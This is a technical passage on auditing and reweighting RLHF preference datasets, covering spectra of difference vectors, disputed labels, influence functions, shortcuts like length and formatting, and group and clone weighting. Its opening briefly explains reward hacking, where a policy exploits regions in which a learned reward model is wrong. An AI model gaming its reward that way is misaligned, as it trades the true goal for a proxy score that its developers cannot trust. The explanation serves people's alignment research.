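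How often a response appears before training also poorly predicts how often it appears afterwards. Under the exponential formula given earlier, a response that the reference model produces once in 10,000 times would make up about 10% of outputs if its reward, multiplied by the strength of training, were 7 higher than that of every other response. The LessWrong post *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions* describes how a policy can then move to regions where the reward model is wrong, even if the reward model is accurate on its training distribution. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward that correlates with the true one under a reference policy and ending up with lower true reward than that policy. Matching the data to the starting model therefore offers less protection the further training moves the policy from that model.

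Ranking a unanimous pair correctly harms no voter, so a pair's rarity doesn't justify letting the reward reverse it, though it may justify putting less effort into preventing a reversal. For disputed pairs, no distribution is neutral. Even the uniform distribution depends on the embedding's coordinates, and the reference model's distribution reflects whatever that model happened to learn. A sensible default is to draw most pairs from the responses the model produces before and during training, then add rare comparisons where an error would do serious harm. The added pairs also shift the balance between voters on disputed questions, so the developer should consider that effect when choosing how many to add.

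## Inspecting a preference dataset before training

A developer needs to know what is in a dataset before changing which pairs it contains or how much each counts, but documentation seldom provides this information. Lambert notes that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and the method used to collect it, and he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest examining normalised difference vectors for imbalance, for instance with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Their results indicate what to look for, though they do not develop the suggestion into a procedure.

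### Steps 1 to 6: the geometry of the pairs

1. Embed both responses in every pair, each together with its prompt, using the model whose final layer will compute the reward. A different encoder would give a different geometry. Include some handmade pairs in which a small change of wording matters, like the 5 mg and 50 mg doses above. If these end up as close together as two paraphrases, a linear reward on this embedding will struggle to separate them.
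2. Subtract one embedding from the other to get the difference vector. A vector of exactly zero means that the two texts are identical, or that a long conversation exceeded the encoder's limit and cut off both responses.
3. Plot the lengths of the difference vectors, overall and for each data source. A spike near zero and a long upper tail are both bad signs. Since a pair's resistance to changes in θ grows with the square of its length, calculate what share of the total squared length belongs to the longest 1% of pairs. Also check whether the typical length depends on direction, as it did in the ellipse example.
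4. Divide each vector by its length, but keep the original lengths on file. This step magnifies any noise in the shortest vectors, so that two responses that differ by a comma count as much as an answer and a refusal. Set such pairs aside first.
5. Run PCA on the normalised vectors without subtracting their mean, which most software does by default. Chosen-minus-rejected vectors have a mean that points towards what labellers prefer, and subtracting it removes variation that affects training. Entering every pair in both orders makes the mean zero and changes nothing else. PCA returns d directions, each with an eigenvalue, which here is the average squared component of the pairs along that direction. The eigenvalues add up to one.
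6. Read the spectrum, which is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Even coverage would make each one 1/d, apart from sampling error. With d = 768 and 10,000 independent uniform pairs, the eigenvalues would range from about 0.5 to 1.6 times 1/d, and with 100,000 pairs from about 0.8 to 1.2 times. Directions far above this range are over-covered, and those far below it are under-covered. To find out what a direction represents, read the pairs with the largest components along it.

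Very short and very long vectors cause different problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that labels on very similar responses can be noisy and expensive, while pairs whose rejected response is always obviously bad may teach only coarse distinctions.

Real embeddings rarely give a flat spectrum, so a developer also needs a baseline to compare the dataset's spectrum with. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses the contrast between two options drawn at random from a corpus. For a preference dataset, a developer can do the equivalent by sampling several responses to each prompt and computing the spectrum of all their differences. If the sampled responses vary a lot in some direction and the dataset's pairs barely do, new pairs could fill the gap. If neither varies, there may be no readable responses that differ in that direction.

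A large eigenvalue marks a direction in which the pairs differ a lot, but voters may not care about that difference. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, ran PCA on 550,000 chosen-minus-rejected vectors and tested each of the top 100 components as a reward. With features from a small reward model, the best component reached 96% accuracy on a test of humour and 80% on one of user-friendliness, compared with 69% and 51% for a single trained reward. However, they picked the best component using the test itself, and each test had only a little over 80 examples. The best of 100 random components would typically reach about 65% on a test that size, so this selection inflated the reported accuracies but does not fully explain them.

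Their mathematical link between PCA and reward training is weaker. It assumes that the difference vectors have a mean of zero, but under that assumption the penalised Bradley-Terry loss they analyse is lowest at θ = 0, which doesn't correspond to any direction. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, as Luo and colleagues point out, so PCA cannot show whether people want more humour or less.

### A balanced spectrum can hide a reversal

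Suppose every pair in a dataset lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal numbers of each. All the lengths are equal, and both eigenvalues are exactly one half, as they would be for uniform data. One camp has 60% of the weight and the vector (3, 1), and the other has 40% and the vector (−1, −3).

| Direction | Score from the 60% camp | Score from the 40% camp | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 0.405 |
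| (0, 1) | 1 | −3 | 0.405 |
| (1, −1.5) | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.203 |

Votes split 60 to 40 along both training directions, so the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the reward gap along each is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. This gives a fitted vector θ of (0.405, 0.405). Both camps prefer the direction (1, −1.5), but the fitted reward gives it a negative score. The camps agree on about 30% of all comparisons, and the fitted reward reverses half of those. On uniform data, θ would point along (1.4, −0.6) and reverse none of them.

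The larger camp cares three times as much about the first coordinate as about the second, and the smaller camp has the opposite priority. A vote along a single axis doesn't show how a voter would trade one coordinate against the other. Only pairs that lie between the axes could show that, and the dataset has none. The spectrum doesn't show this gap because it depends only on averages of squares and products of coordinates, which are the same here as for uniform data.

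The same thing can happen in any number of dimensions if the pairs lie along d perpendicular axes. A further check is to draw normalised vectors two at a time and compute the cosine of the angle between them. The average squared cosine is 1/d for any flat spectrum, so it adds no information beyond the spectrum. The average fourth power is more informative. It is 3/(d(d + 2)) for uniform data, or 0.375 in two dimensions, compared with 0.5 in the example. With 768 axes, it would be about 257 times the uniform value. A surplus of cosines near 1 or −1 means that the pairs are concentrated along a few directions, but the lack of a surplus does not prove that coverage is even.

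An uneven spectrum is not conclusive either, because normally distributed difference vectors guarantee PO no matter how unequal their spread is, as shown above. The spectrum is most useful for deciding which pairs to read and where to look for missing ones.

### Step 7: unanimous and disputed pairs

None of the training pairs in that example is unanimous. This is a warning sign, but a developer would need repeated labels for each pair, or a label under each principle, to see it.

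Datasets with several labels per pair show roughly how much disagreement a single label can hide. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, which has four annotations for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences were removed.

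The number of labels a developer needs for each pair depends on who the voters are. For a large population, the developer needs 59 agreeing labels to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of people dissent. If the voters are five written principles, five labels are enough, provided they are accurate. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only 59% of the truly unanimous pairs will look unanimous, and so will 7% of the pairs that split four to one. Taking the majority of three labels for each principle would raise the 59% to 87%, but a language model asked three times may well repeat its mistake.

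A random sample of a few hundred pairs is enough to estimate how common unanimity is. It is a concern if the sample has almost no unanimous pairs, or if their difference vectors are much shorter than those of the disputed pairs, since the disputed pairs can then outweigh them. Disagreement does not always mean that labellers want different things, because those who are content with either response may split almost at random. Asking them separately whether each response is acceptable would reveal this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what pooled labels measure when several responses to a prompt are acceptable.

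If nobody has labelled the pairs under each principle, a developer can score them with a separate reward model for each objective. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair reward-consistent if every reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. In HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs failed this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer should count two kinds of failure separately. If the reward models disagree with each other, the pair is probably disputed. If they all score the rejected response higher, the label itself is suspect.

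Xu and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent pairs cause conflict in training. They took a model trained to be harmless, then trained it for helpfulness with DPO on different parts of the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
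| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

The consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the gain in helpfulness, which Xu and colleagues think may be partly because there were fewer of them. A large share of inconsistent pairs therefore predicts a conflict between objectives, but those pairs can still be useful for training. The accompanying theorem states that, for existing multi-objective methods, the gradient added by a second objective opposes the first if and only if the pair is inconsistent. The theorem applies only to individual pairs. A linear reward model trained only on consistent pairs can still misrank a pair outside the dataset on which all objectives agree, for example if all the training pairs lie in a narrow range of directions.

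### Step 8: near-duplicates

Near-duplicates can occur within a pair or between pairs. Those within a pair produce the spike near zero in step 3. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open preference datasets by scoring both responses in each pair with a separate reward model. In HelpSteer, the score differences clustered around zero, which they attribute to near-identical responses. A developer should read some of these pairs before deleting them, because the unanimous pair that training reversed in the six-response example also had nearly identical responses.

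Developers can find the second kind by grouping the pairs by prompt, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation, and then searching the embeddings for close neighbours. Having far fewer distinct prompts than pairs is a warning sign. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports that one of its evaluation sets began with 24,806 pairs but only 14,662 distinct prompts, and that 89% of the pairs came from two versions of UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues also found that TuluDPO, the largest general dataset in their audit, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Merging the two unintentionally gives the shared material extra weight. Repeated prompts can also leak into the validation set and make a reward model look more accurate than it is, so all the pairs for one prompt should stay on the same side of the split.

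### Step 9: label noise

The first step is to check whether the labels carry a signal in the selected embedding, by comparing the mean of the normalised chosen-minus-rejected vectors with the mean after randomly swapping chosen and rejected within pairs. With 10,000 pairs, random swaps give a mean of length about 0.01, so a mean of similar length from the original labels suggests that the labels are close to noise or that the embedding misses what labellers responded to. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a similar control and found that chosen and rejected responses formed largely overlapping clouds whose distinct centres merged when the labels were shuffled.

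A second check compares the labels with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues audited (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, possibly because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot. A language model also rated the prompts, and more than three quarters were good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer, where 35% were average or worse. Responses to higher-rated prompts tended to get higher reward scores.

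The 20–30% mismatch rate does not show that 20–30% of these labels are wrong. The reward model matched the labels about as well as InstructGPT's labellers matched each other. If the labels and the reward model made independent errors at the same rate, 75% agreement would imply that about 15% of the labels were wrong. The reward model was also trained on other preference datasets, so it may share their biases, although Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model. Pairs that people disagree about are bound to be common among the mismatches, so a developer who discards every mismatch, as one step of Djuhera and colleagues' filtering recipe does, will remove some real disagreement along with the errors. A source whose agreement rate is far below the others is more worth investigating than any single mismatch.

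Individual annotators can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where one annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on similar prompts. Such gaps were routine for the typical annotator, not just for a few careless ones. Some gaps may be justified, since similar prompts can differ in ways that matter. Showing annotators the same few pairs twice would measure inconsistency more cleanly.

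### Tracing a pair's effect with influence functions

None of these checks measures what a suspicious pair does to the reward model. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model for each pair. They give the rate at which the loss on a validation set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence of pair i = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss, gᵥ is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how strongly the other pairs limit a change in the model's parameters. If the value is positive, giving the pair more weight would increase the validation loss.

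In the balanced-spectrum example, let the validation set be the single unanimous comparison (1, −1.5). The training votes have these influences:

| Preferred direction in the training vote | Who casts it | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 60% camp | −1.8 |
| (−1, 0) | 40% camp | +2.8 |
| (0, 1) | 60% camp | +2.8 |
| (0, −1) | 40% camp | −4.1 |

The smaller camp cast the harmful votes on the first axis, and the larger camp cast them on the second. Both camps voted honestly, so harmful influence is a reason to inspect a pair or reconsider its weight, but it does not show that the label is wrong.

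Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested how well influence functions find wrong labels. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second version, they flipped 4.2% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and ranked the pairs by influence on validation sets built to be free of the bias. A flipped pair ranked above an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Chance would give 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%. Influence also detected flipped labels better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but newer language models might do much better than those two.

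They next applied the method to the original labels. People reviewed the 100 pairs it flagged as having the most harmful influence on the concise validation set, along with 100 random pairs, and judged 47 of the flagged pairs mislabelled, against 13 of the random ones. Of the other flagged pairs, 38 had correct labels and 15 were ties, so a developer who flipped or deleted all the flagged pairs without review would be wrong about half the time.

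The validation set determines what the method can find. In these experiments 50 suitable examples were enough, but when Min and colleagues took the validation pairs from HelpSteer2, the 80% figure for length fell to 62%. For PO, the natural validation set consists of unanimous pairs, and identifying them again requires labels under each principle.

The computation is manageable for a moderately sized model. Min and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, but each pair's gradient had 42 million entries. They compressed it to about 65,000, which cut the time for 100,000 pairs from 28.8 hours to just over 11. They also approximated the inverse of H and could not measure the error directly in a model of this size. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) describes a design that needs less computation, with about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and 100 validation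 pairs. It left out the original posts to save computation, so its reward model could score how a summary read but not whether it was faithful to the post.

### Step 10: shortcuts

A shortcut is a superficial feature that predicts the label, such as response length. The simplest check is to count how often labellers chose the longer response. A rate far above 50% is a warning, though longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete. A developer can then look at pairs whose responses are similar in length to see whether anything besides length predicts the labels.

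Counting works only for features that someone thought to count. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find features automatically in three steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference vector from about four of 32 learned features.
2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and they keep the feature only if the results correlate significantly with its actual values.
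3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that a response wins, holding the difference in word count constant.

The first two steps do not use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying for any. They show which preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content. Reweighting PRISM's labels cannot add comparisons that the dataset lacks.

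The third step shows what annotators rewarded. These are some of the largest effects:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

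Inspection should catch shortcuts such as the strong effect of formatting on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The first and third rows point to a different problem. LMArena users penalised refusals, while the annotators of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, penalised answers to dangerous requests. A developer who pools the two datasets therefore gets conflicting preferences about refusals.

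The 32 features captured about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance, so they don't describe much of what labellers responded to. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The effects are correlations, but a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects what the labellers had in mind.

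*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model. For each group of related features, it computes how many more are active on the chosen response than on the rejected one. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles that people can check for bias. A developer without a constitution could also use these principles as provisional voters in step 7, after removing any that merely describe a shortcut.

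## Reweighting and relabelling the pairs already collected

An inspection may reveal crowded directions, difference vectors of very unequal length, near-duplicate responses, or one group that cast most of the votes. A developer can correct some of these problems without new data by changing a pair's weight, its scale in the loss, or its label. Hollender and Kraiczy recommend rescaling lengths and leave the other changes to future work. Most of the methods below therefore come from research with other aims, and none guarantees PO for responses outside a real dataset.

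### A refit by hand

In the medicine example, the two camps are the 60% of voters at (1, 0) for helpfulness and the 40% at (0, 1) for harmlessness. Suppose a dataset contains three difference vectors. The camps split 60 to 40 on two of them, (3, −1) and (1, −3), which each have weight 1. Everyone prefers the third, (0.1, 0.2), which has weight w. As before, PO in every direction requires a nonzero θ with no negative coordinate.

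If a share q of voters prefers x and the score gap is small, the average Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is close to

log 2 − (q − ½)⟨θ, x⟩ + ⟨θ, x⟩²/8.

Setting the derivative of the weighted total to zero gives

θ = 4S⁻¹ Σ w(q − ½)x, where S = Σ w xxᵀ.

The sum on the right adds up the pulls of the pairs. The second-moment matrix S measures their resistance to changes in θ.

| Weight w of the unanimous pair | Fitted θ | Score of (0.1, 0.2) | Unanimous directions reversed |
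|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.117, −0.080) | −0.004 | 38% |
| 0.5 | (0.134, −0.059) | +0.002 | 27% |
| 1.25 | (0.185, 0.001) | +0.019 | None |

The fit ranks the unanimous pair correctly once w exceeds 0.43, but it satisfies PO in every direction only when w exceeds 1.24. (Solving the exact Bradley-Terry equations gives 0.42 and 1.22.) Between the two thresholds, a developer who checks only the training pairs will see no violation, even though the reward still reverses some other unanimous directions. At w = 0.5, for example, it gives (0.1, 0.3) a negative score.

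### Dividing score gaps by length

The unanimous pair needs so much extra weight because its difference vector is only 0.22 long, while the other two have length 3.16. Length normalisation removes this handicap by replacing the loss on each pair with

log(1 + exp(−⟨θ, x⟩/‖x‖)),

where x points from the rejected response to the preferred one. The developer embeds both responses, subtracts, divides the score gap by the length of the difference, and trains as usual. At w = 0.25, this changes the fitted vector in the example to about (0.84, 0.30), which satisfies PO in every direction.

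The new θ has the wrong scale for unnormalised responses. It gives (3, −1) a raw gap of 2.2, or a predicted vote of 90%, although only 60% of voters prefer that direction. Before using the reward in reinforcement learning, the developer should multiply θ by a positive constant fitted on held-out pairs. This rescaling leaves every ranking unchanged.

The more serious risk, noted earlier, is that normalisation magnifies noise in nearly identical pairs. If rewording shifts an embedding by 0.1 at right angles to the difference vector, a vector of length 3.16 turns by about 2°, but one of length 0.22 turns by 24°. Dividing each vector by its length or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, limits this effect.

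In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, NormBT, on language models. They found that among pairs a reward model got equally wrong, those whose two responses had more distant representations produced larger updates. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and received the weakest updates. For example, a correct program and one with a single logical error may have almost the same representation.

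NormBT multiplies the loss on each pair by

μ/(‖h₁ − h₂‖ + ε),

where h₁ and h₂ are the final-layer representations of the two responses, μ is a running average of the distance between paired responses, and ε is a small constant. Xie and colleagues trained reward models from gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. They report consistent improvements over the ordinary loss, including gains of more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category. They did not design the method to secure PO, and an average accuracy can rise while some unanimous pairs remain reversed.

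NormBT divides the loss itself by the pair's length, which equalises the pulls but leaves a resistance proportional to length, whereas the theorem about uniform directions divides the gap inside the loss, which gives every pair the same resistance. NormBT's normalisation is enough in the worked example, because it multiplies the relative weight of the unanimous pair by 14. In the earlier ellipse example, PO requires θ to be at least 45°, but the small-gap formula puts NormBT's fit at about 36°, slightly worse than the 39° from ordinary training.

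Which version is better depends on how voters make mistakes. The theorem assumes that voters label even the closest pair without error. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that in the Bradley-Terry model, larger reward gaps make a preference more reliable, so labels on very short vectors are nearly random. If every voter errs in this way and the gaps are small, then q − ½ is about a quarter of the average voter's score for x. The formula for θ then returns the average voter regardless of the weights and lengths, provided the pairs span the space. In that case, neither ordinary training nor NormBT needs correction. Dividing the gap inside the loss would introduce a bias if lengths depended on direction.

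A developer with repeated labels can check whether normalisation is reasonable by grouping pairs by length and measuring agreement in each group. If agreement barely changes with length, normalisation is reasonable. If agreement rises steadily with length from about 50%, the short pairs should have less influence.

### Evening out the directions

Equal lengths don't help if most pairs point the same way. One remedy is to weight each pair by the inverse of the density of pairs around its direction:

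wᵢ = 1/ρ(xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖).

The developer normalises the vectors, estimates the density ρ from each vector's distance to its neighbours, and gives rare directions more weight. This works well with two or three dimensions and plenty of pairs, but it fails with 768 dimensions. A nearest-neighbour estimate then depends on the distance raised to the power 767, so a 1% error in the distance changes the weight by a factor of about 2,000. Projecting the vectors onto a few principal components makes the estimate usable but ignores imbalance in the other directions.

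A less ambitious target is to equalise the second-moment matrix. The developer chooses non-negative weights such that

Σ wᵢ x̂ᵢx̂ᵢᵀ = (W/d)I,

where x̂ᵢ is the normalised difference vector, W is the total weight and I is the identity matrix. Many sets of weights may satisfy this equation, and the one with the smallest sum of squares for a given W keeps the effective sample size as large as possible. Finding it is a quadratic program, a standard type of convex optimisation problem. The resistance is then the same in every direction, so S no longer tilts the fit.

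In the worked example, the solution gives 45% of the weight to (3, −1), 12% to (1, −3) and 43% to the unanimous pair. The fitted vector is roughly (1.14, 1.33), which satisfies PO. It also puts more weight on harmlessness than on helpfulness, although 60% of the voters care only about helpfulness. The unanimous pair leans towards harmlessness, and the method increased its weight for purely geometrical reasons.

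Equalising S does not guarantee PO either, because the pulls can still point the wrong way. In the earlier example with a flat spectrum, S was already balanced, yet the reward reversed half of the unanimous directions. The equation can also be impossible to satisfy. With 768 dimensions it contains 295,296 separate conditions, so a dataset with fewer pairs will normally have no exact solution. A developer can then accept an approximate solution or balance only the leading principal components.

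The developer can instead change the coordinates and leave all the weights alone. In this procedure, known as Tyler's estimator, the developer multiplies every difference vector by S^(−1/2), rescales the results to length one, recomputes S, and repeats until S is nearly a multiple of the identity. The developer then fits θ in the new coordinates and converts it back as described earlier. However, the shape of the dataset now determines how much each voter's vector counts. These methods for handling directions follow from the algebra of the loss, but they seem to have no published test on a language model.

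### Down-weighting near-duplicate responses

Sometimes the collected pairs include some responses more often than others, which can change which response ranks first. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins, even with unlimited data. They also found that, in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric vehicle, a moderate change in how often each answer served as the alternative changed the top-ranked answer.

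Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, aim for a reward that hardly changes when someone adds a near-copy of an existing response. They prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training with a penalty on large scores does not have this property. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Choose a region of the embedding space to represent all possible responses.
2. Give each response y a weight w(y) equal to the fraction of the region that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset.
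3. Multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of its two responses, w(x)w(y), and multiply the penalty on each response's score by its weight.

For responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in a unit square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response, at (0.9, 1), changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the near-copy and its original share the remaining 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards also change little if the new response is close enough to the original. The result holds when every pair has enough labels to reveal the true vote shares and every voter's reward changes gradually across the embedding space.

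The choice of region can determine which response wins on a disputed question. In the medicine example, the weighted method ranks A (the exact dose without warnings) above B (the usual range with warnings) only if the vague response C has less than 20% of the total weight. If both coordinates of the region run from 0 to 2, C has 37% of the weight and B wins. Extending both to 4 cuts C's share to 9%, and A wins.

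Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini wrote with a focus on food, art or romance. The same model simulated three types of annotator with different interests. The team built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons, one of which also included descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-copy of the food topic. Adding restaurants changed the highest-rated topic from romance to art under ordinary training, but the average rewards of the three topics stayed roughly the same with clone weights.

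This is a small test on one prompt, with simulated annotators. Procaccia and colleagues estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random vectors from a cube in the embedding space. In about 1,500 dimensions, nearly all such vectors are far from every response, so the weights may be a poor measure of local crowding. They acknowledge that many vectors in the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. Romance still ranked first when they used a second region, closer to the observed responses.

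Weights based on nearest neighbours can also differ greatly between two near-copies. In the square, the original at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.025 and its copy has 0.395. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), a paper on combining benchmark results, shows that this is partly unavoidable. If a weighting rule satisfies symmetry and a natural continuity condition on groups of clones, two points can receive very different weights even as the distance between them shrinks to zero.

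*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) constructs weights differently. It links all items within a chosen distance of each other, assigns weights from the resulting graph, and averages the weights over a range of distances up to a maximum. Choosing the maximum means deciding explicitly how close two items must be to count as clones, which is the key judgement. If the embedding puts instructions for 5 mg and 50 mg within that distance, the method will treat a dangerous error as a copy of the correct answer.

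### Weighting voters and groups

If one group supplied most of the labels, a developer can give each group g a chosen share α of the total loss by setting the weight of its pairs to

w = α_g / (g's share of the pairs).

Weighting groups of labellers requires a record of who labelled each pair. On the idealised uniform dataset, group weights only change the average of the voters' vectors, so any positive weights preserve PO and the developer can choose them to settle disputes. On other datasets, the choice of weights can determine whether PO holds. In the worked example with w = 0.25, giving the camps equal weight cancels the effect of both disputed pairs, so the unanimous pair determines θ. This restores PO, but only while the helpfulness camp has between about 48% and 52% of the weight.

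*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that take information about the user as an input, and compares group reweighting with ordinary training on two datasets of personal preferences.

| Dataset | Method | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | Ordinary training | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| DSP | Group reweighting | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Personal-LLM | Ordinary training | 56.7% | 87.9% |
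| Personal-LLM | Group reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% |

On DSP, the minority gained 41 points and the majority lost about two. Zhao and colleagues say reweighting tends to help minorities at the majority's expense, but on Personal-LLM both groups gained. P-RLHF, an existing method that personalises the reward, reached 69.7% for the DSP minority and 78.4% for the majority, so information about the user, rather than the weights, may account for most of the improvement. A reward model that gives everyone the same score cannot use that information, so when two groups disagree on a pair, it can match only one group's preference.

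Shirali and colleagues show what else a record of the voters makes possible. They prove that no method can learn which response has the highest average reward across user types from anonymous labels. If every type labels every pair, a consistent method exists, meaning that it finds the right policy with enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types happen to agree. A short calculation shows why those pairs are sufficient. Suppose that type u has a reward gap g_u on a pair and votes according to the Bradley-Terry model. The odds that all types vote for one response, against all voting for the other, are

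∏ σ(g_u) / ∏ σ(−g_u) = exp(Σ g_u).

Training on the agreed pairs therefore recovers the sum of the types' rewards, which ranks responses in the same order as the average. But it leaves a much smaller dataset: if five types are nearly indifferent, they all agree on only about 6% of pairs. For methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preferences, Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss can use the remaining pairs. The calculation also depends on voters making Bradley-Terry errors. Voters who never err give the same vote on a pair however strong their preference, so the size of the gaps can't be inferred from their agreement.

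### Replacing repeated labels with the majority

Relabelling changes the votes but not the weights. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose collecting several labels for each pair, replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice, and training with the usual loss. If every pair of responses has a label and each response's score can vary freely, the fitted reward ranks responses by their number of majority wins, which is the Copeland rule. As with the Borda count, the ranking depends on each response's total vote share, but majority labels make each share zero or one, so the total is the number of wins. In the medicine example, A has two wins, B one and C none, so relabelling moves A from second place to first.

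Xiao and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to the relabelled pairs satisfies both PO and PMC when each voter has a complete ranking. The result requires a small penalty on large scores, because without one the loss has no finite minimum when the majority labels form a consistent ranking. It also requires that each response's score can be set independently, since Ge and colleagues showed that a linear reward trained on majority labels can still violate PO.

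In the worked example, majority labels turn both 60–40 splits into 100–0, which multiplies the initial pull of the disputed pairs by five and leaves that of the unanimous pair unchanged. A heavily penalised or briefly trained reward would still reverse the unanimous pair at w = 0.25. With no penalty and unlimited training, the fit would rank all three pairs correctly, because (1, 0) can do so.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF often already satisfies majority axioms. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses, so every recorded vote share is zero or one and ordinary training coincides with majority relabelling. Under this assumption, they prove that training satisfies PMC and ranks a response first if it beats all the others. PO can fail because the labels may form a cycle. If the labels rank A above B, B above C and C above A, all three responses get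 the same score, even though each pair's single vote counts as unanimous.

They offer this to explain RLHF's practical success, but each majority in the theorem is a single vote. When one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in InstructGPT, training reproduces that annotator's ranking. In the medicine example, the annotator would come from the smaller camp 40% of the time. If a different random voter labels each pair, all three labels match the population's majorities only 36% of the time. Real reward models also share parameters across prompts, so single labels on many similar pairs act like repeated labels on one pair, and minority votes again counteract majority votes.

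Finding the majority label for a large population takes many labels, and Xiao and colleagues name the need for more labellers and data as their method's main limitation. If the population splits 60 to 40, the majority of five random labels is wrong about 32% of the time, and reducing the error to 2% takes about 100 labels. Their result is theoretical, and they did not train a language model to test it.

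They suggest a different relabelling for developers who want the language model's outputs to reflect the spread of opinion. It replaces the vote share on a pair with

pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ),

where pᵢ is the share of voters who rank response i first. In the medicine example, this gives A and B target probabilities of 60% and 40%, and C gets zero. The approximation ignores everything below first place. If nobody ranks either of two responses first, the formula is undefined, even if every voter prefers one to the other.

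### Correcting labels and learning the weights

Some methods use the model itself to estimate which pairs are reliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to every pair whose label matches the model's own ranking and adjusts the weights only of pairs whose label contradicts it. In DPO training with 10–30% of the labels deliberately flipped, evaluators preferred the resulting language model to one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. The paper also shows that one label per pair is enough to identify flipped labels only when the reward gap is large compared with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

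This approach suits random errors but is risky when voters disagree. Once the model's predictions match the majority on a disputed question, they contradict every honest minority vote, so the method may reduce the minority's influence further.

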